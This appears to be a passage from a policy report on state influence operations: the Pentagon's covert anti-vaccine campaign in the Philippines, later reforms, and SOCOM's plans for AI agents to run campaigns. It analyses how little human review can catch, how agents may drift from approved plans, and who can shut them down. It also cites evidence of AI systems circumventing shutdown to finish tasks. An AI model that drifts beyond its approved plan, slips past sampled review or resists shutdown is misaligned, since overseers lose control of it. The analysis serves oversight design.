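| Limit at home | No action intended to influence American politics or opinion | No clandestine operation designed to do so |

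The change also moved oversight to the armed services committees. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) explains that these committees oversee traditional military activities, however secret. Section 1631 also required the Pentagon to have an independent body, separate from the units that run its information operations, measure the operations' effects. Few of the sponsors described earlier had anything like that.

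### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

In spring 2020 the US military began using fake accounts to discredit Chinese medical aid in the Philippines, and later Chinese vaccines. According to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), General Jonathan Braga, who commanded special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed his superiors in Washington for the campaign after Chinese officials suggested, without evidence, that an American service member had brought the virus to Wuhan. Soldiers and contractors in Tampa, Florida, posed as Filipinos, and Reuters identified at least 300 of their accounts on X. Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Central Asia, ran its own version that played on fears that the vaccines contained pork gelatin.

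At least six senior State Department officials objected to the Pentagon's campaign, saying a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. Their objection might once have ended it, because the Pentagon used to need embassy approval for psychological operations in peacetime. But in 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, had signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the State Department in operations against China or Russia. A senior officer involved in the campaign told Reuters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud." Reuters does not name any official who approved the vaccine message itself.

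Facebook warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that its staff had easily identified the military's fake accounts. The military asked the company to leave them up because many were used for counterterrorism. It also promised to stop the COVID propaganda, but did not. Soon after Joe Biden took office in January 2021, Facebook complained to the National Security Council, and by spring the council had ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messaging. Some anti-vaccine posts still appeared through April, and other deceptive posts about the pandemic continued into the summer. Reuters could not establish why the posts continued.

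The campaign ran for a little over a year, and most of that time passed before the White House ordered it to stop. Software that stopped immediately would have shortened only the time after the order. The people writing the posts were doing broadly what their commanders wanted, so the failure was within the government, where one part discouraged the use of vaccines while another promoted them.

Nobody knows how many people the campaign dissuaded from getting vaccinated. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated, but supplies were short, and a scare over a dengue vaccine had already damaged public trust. The danger was foreseeable because the CIA had earlier used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme in Pakistan to look for Osama bin Laden, and its discovery led to attacks on health workers vaccinating people against polio.

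### What the 2022 review changed

Before the public heard of the Pentagon's clandestine online operations, a draft Pentagon review had concluded that policies, training and oversight all needed tightening. Its leaders did little with the draft, Nakashima reported in *Pentagon opens sweeping review of clandestine psychological operations* (Washington Post, September 2022). *Unheard Voice* (2022), a study by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory of pro-Western fake accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed that summer, prompted them to act. Within weeks Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, told commands to account for their online operations, including whom they targeted and how well the operations worked. A spokesman confirmed this new review but neither confirmed nor denied that the military had run the accounts (Malay Mail, 2022).

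Officials traced much of the trouble to the 2019 law. One told Nakashima that commanders were very eager to use their new powers, and contractors were just as eager for the work, but military leaders had no training in overseeing "technically complex operations conducted by contractors". Officials also told the newspaper that fake accounts had spread truthful information about the origin of the virus. Two years later, Reuters revealed that the effort had included the anti-vaccine posts. Both reports can be true if they describe different posts, but anyone who relied on the first would have badly underestimated what the military had done.

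The review found that commanders had too little control over their contractors and that the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, had done too little to hide where the accounts came from. The Pentagon then rescinded parts of Esper's order. The policy now requires commanders to work closely with American diplomats in the country they want to influence, and it restricts messages aimed at whole populations. In February 2024 General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

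*Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) describes what may be the result. DiResta, who had worked on the Stanford study, examined seven linked news sites that acknowledge US government funding but do not mention the military. The sites do not appear to rely on fake people for promotion. General Dynamics IT buys Google advertisements for all seven, and their posts on X have drawn over 67 million views, apparently also through paid promotion. Spanish posts from one site, Entorno Diario, which covered Latin America, averaged about 247,000 views each, while similar posts in English averaged 18.

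Paid promotion is much easier to supervise than a network of fake personas. Entorno Diario reached its 56 million views with 227 posts, few enough for an official to read in a morning. Most of the claims in a sample of its articles were accurate, although the selection was consistently hostile to China. The timing alone does not prove that the review caused the change. Readers still had trouble finding out who was paying, and DiResta found only one user who correctly identified the American government.

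### Approval in Russia, China and Iran

No comparable set of rules is public for the other main sponsors. Leaks and disclosures show officials setting tasks and receiving reports, but rarely show anyone approving a campaign. The evidence on Doppelganger comes closest. In a 2024 affidavit, the US Justice Department said that the Social Design Agency worked under the direction of the Russian presidential administration, and named Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. The affidavit drew on a company executive's notes of meetings with administration officials.

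In China, the evidence mostly concerns lower levels of government. OpenAI linked "Data Center Bandwagon" to provincial government clients but did not identify the officials who commissioned the work. Contractors may not need detailed orders, because they could treat a published five-year plan as a very broad standing instruction. The false claims that ChatGPT had leaked users' data began in late 2025. OpenAI notes that they followed a Communist Party meeting that had made AI a strategic priority, and compares them with earlier Chinese campaigns against foreign rare-earth companies, another industry that Beijing had marked as strategic. The timing does not show that anyone read the plan as an instruction.

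Documents link named Iranian state institutions to the work but do not show who above them approved it. The network that ran "Viktor" had an approval committee, but it belonged to the exiled opposition.

### Special Operations Command's wish list

The American military wants to automate more of this work. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes a list of technology that US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) hoped to buy within five to seven years. The list included teams of AI agents that would "increase the scale of influence operations" by collecting online discussion, analysing it and replying in line with the military's objectives. SOCOM also wanted the agents to be able to "suppress dissenting arguments", and it wanted simulated societies on which planners could rehearse campaigns.

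SOCOM's reason was that online debate moves too fast for its personnel. Its spokesman, Dan Lessard, said that Pentagon policy requires "human oversight and decision-making" for all such systems. These positions are compatible only if people make decisions other than approving each reply, and Lessard did not specify which decisions in his statement.

Another item on the list could conflict with the ban on influencing Americans. SOCOM wanted software that would research people who tried to discredit its messages and then write messages tailored to them. The best-known of these critics worked at two American organisations, Stanford and Graphika. Lessard said the operations do not target the American public, but an agent could exclude American critics only if it recognised them as American, and accounts do not always reveal nationality.

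Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that outsiders could easily hijack the agents. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, feared that officers dealing with an unfamiliar country would rely on a model that gave them the answers they wanted. Yayboke, who is also an executive at the data company FilterLabs.AI, argues in favour of agents in *Channeling Augustus*. He says they can work out whom to address and when, while people check their sources and keep "multiple points of control". He would ban domestic use and any content that encourages harm to civilians.

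Later announcements are less specific. JSOU's *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition* (2025), from the military's special operations university, urges commanders to write AI into their doctrine. CDO Magazine's *SOCOM Invites Third Parties to Showcase Agentic AI Capabilities* (2025) reports that in December 2025 SOCOM invited companies to demonstrate agentic AI at a Florida range in April 2026, but the invitation covered special operations in general. SOCOM's wish list does not show that it bought the technology, and there is no public evidence that it has used agents to run an influence campaign.

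### How much reading a campaign requires

If 1,000 accounts each post 20 times a day, reading all 20,000 posts at 30 seconds each takes about 167 hours, which requires 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Covering weekends raises the staff to about 30.

A government could easily afford 30 reviewers, if it could find enough people who knew the language and the politics. Reviewing posts quickly enough would be harder. With one daytime shift, a reply drafted just after the reviewers went home would wait 16 hours. With seven reviewers on each of three shifts, the team could clear 840 posts an hour, but about 833 would arrive in an average hour, so any busy hour would create a backlog. Either delay would prevent the real-time replies that SOCOM wanted.

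The sponsor can read fewer posts and accept more risk. The table is based on one post in 1,000 being dangerous, or 20 a day, and on the generous assumption that reviewers recognise every dangerous post they read before publication.

| Method | Reading per day | Dangerous posts published per day |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 167 hours | 0 |
| Read the 5 per cent that a second model flags, if it catches 90 per cent of the dangerous posts | 8 hours 20 minutes | 2 |
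| Read a random 2 per cent | 3 hours 20 minutes | 19 or 20 |
| Approve only the plan | None | 20 |

Random sampling stops very few dangerous posts, but it does reveal a persistent fault. The 2 per cent sample has a 33 per cent chance of including at least one dangerous post on a given day and a 94 per cent chance over a week. By then about 137 of the week's 140 dangerous posts would be public. If the agents made only one terrible mistake, such as forging an evacuation order, the sample would have a 2 per cent chance of catching it.

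Flagging looks like a much better use of effort, but the 90 per cent figure is invented, and a second model may miss the same problems as the first. A sponsor could also require a person to approve every post on a few sensitive subjects, such as health or military movements. That would work only if the sponsor knew in advance which subjects were dangerous.

American law regulates plans, not individual posts. The December 2022 rule in the U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to describe a plan's objectives, audience, methods, cost and expected duration. The Pentagon has 48 hours to tell Congress, and in that time agents publishing 20,000 posts a day could publish 40,000. It must also report any change in scope. A commander who redirects a campaign knows the scope has changed, but an agent may gradually move to a new audience because it gets more replies there, and nobody may notice unless someone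 regularly compares its output with the approved plan.

Checking every post against the plan would not have prevented the vaccine campaign, because the posts followed the plan. The diplomats objected to the plan itself, but Esper's order had removed their power to block it.

### Who can stop a campaign

Four parties can interrupt a campaign run by agents, and each controls a different part of it. The server host in the table is the company that rents out the computers the agents' software runs on.

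| Who acts | On a hosted model | On an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Can cancel the work and cut off the money, but may depend on a contractor to shut down the agents | Can switch off its own machines, but not copies that others run |
| Model maker | Can close the customer's account | Cannot reach downloaded copies |
| Social platform | Can remove accounts and posts on its own service | The same |
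| Server host | Can shut down the agent's software if it runs on rented machines | Can shut down both agent and model if they run on rented machines; has no power over machines the sponsor owns |

Outsiders usually stop only part of a campaign. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind "Tech and Tariffs", while X, apparently acting independently, suspended accounts in the connected network that posted about ChatGPT. Operators who lose only their ChatGPT accounts can keep posting on X, writing by hand or with another model, and those who lose only their X accounts still have their model and can look for new accounts.

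The sponsor has the most complete power to stop a campaign, provided it knows where all the agents are. It should not rely on telling an agent to stop. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list evidence that some AI systems have circumvented shutdown mechanisms to finish a task, although no agent running an influence campaign is known to have done so. The sponsor can instead revoke the agent's passwords and switch off its machines, which doesn't require the agent's cooperation.

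Stopping new posts does not remove the old ones. The anti-vaccine campaign ended in mid-2021, but X removed the accounts Reuters had found only after Reuters asked about them for an investigation published in 2024. Anyone could still come across the posts for up to three years after the campaign ended.

Evidence of who ran a campaign can last even longer. Entorno Diario went offline after about two years, but DiResta recovered 553 of its pages from a public web archive. Four of the other sites shared a tracking tag with an older site that openly named Central Command as its sponsor. Google's public register of advertisers showed who was paying. A sponsor that shuts down a campaign can delete its own logs, but it has no control over these records or any records kept by the maker of a hosted model.

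### Do rules bind only the states that already have them?

Some officials and analysts argue that restraint gives rivals an advantage. A senior defence official told Nakashima that "ceding an entire domain to an adversary would be unwise", though the official also wanted stronger limits. William Marcellino of the research organisation RAND told The Intercept that countering Chinese and Russian campaigns probably requires AI on a similar scale. They are right that an American statute does not restrain Russia, China or Iran, and there is no public evidence that those governments have anything like the American system for notifying a legislature.

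But the United States seems to have gained little from the freedom it had. *Unheard Voice* found that most of the fake accounts' posts received no more than a handful of likes or reposts, and that only 19 per cent of the accounts had over 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data declared their connection to the American military. The vaccine campaign put the health of people in a friendly country at risk and embarrassed the Pentagon when it became public. A rule that let the diplomats block it would have helped the United States whatever China did. Michael Lumpkin, a former Pentagon official who handled information operations policy, would keep clandestine influence work but give it a narrow role under "intrusive oversight".

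A more serious problem is that the rules bind even the United States only loosely. Congress relaxed them in 2019 because commanders found them an obstacle, and the Pentagon made little use of its first review. The pressure that led to change came from outside the military, first from Facebook and then from the researchers at Stanford and Graphika. Platforms and researchers can also act against Russian, Chinese and Iranian campaigns without those governments accepting any rule. But they may not treat every sponsor alike. In 2020 Facebook complained privately to the Pentagon and left some of the accounts active, whereas in 2026 Meta removed the Iranian network of fake Americans and published a report about it.
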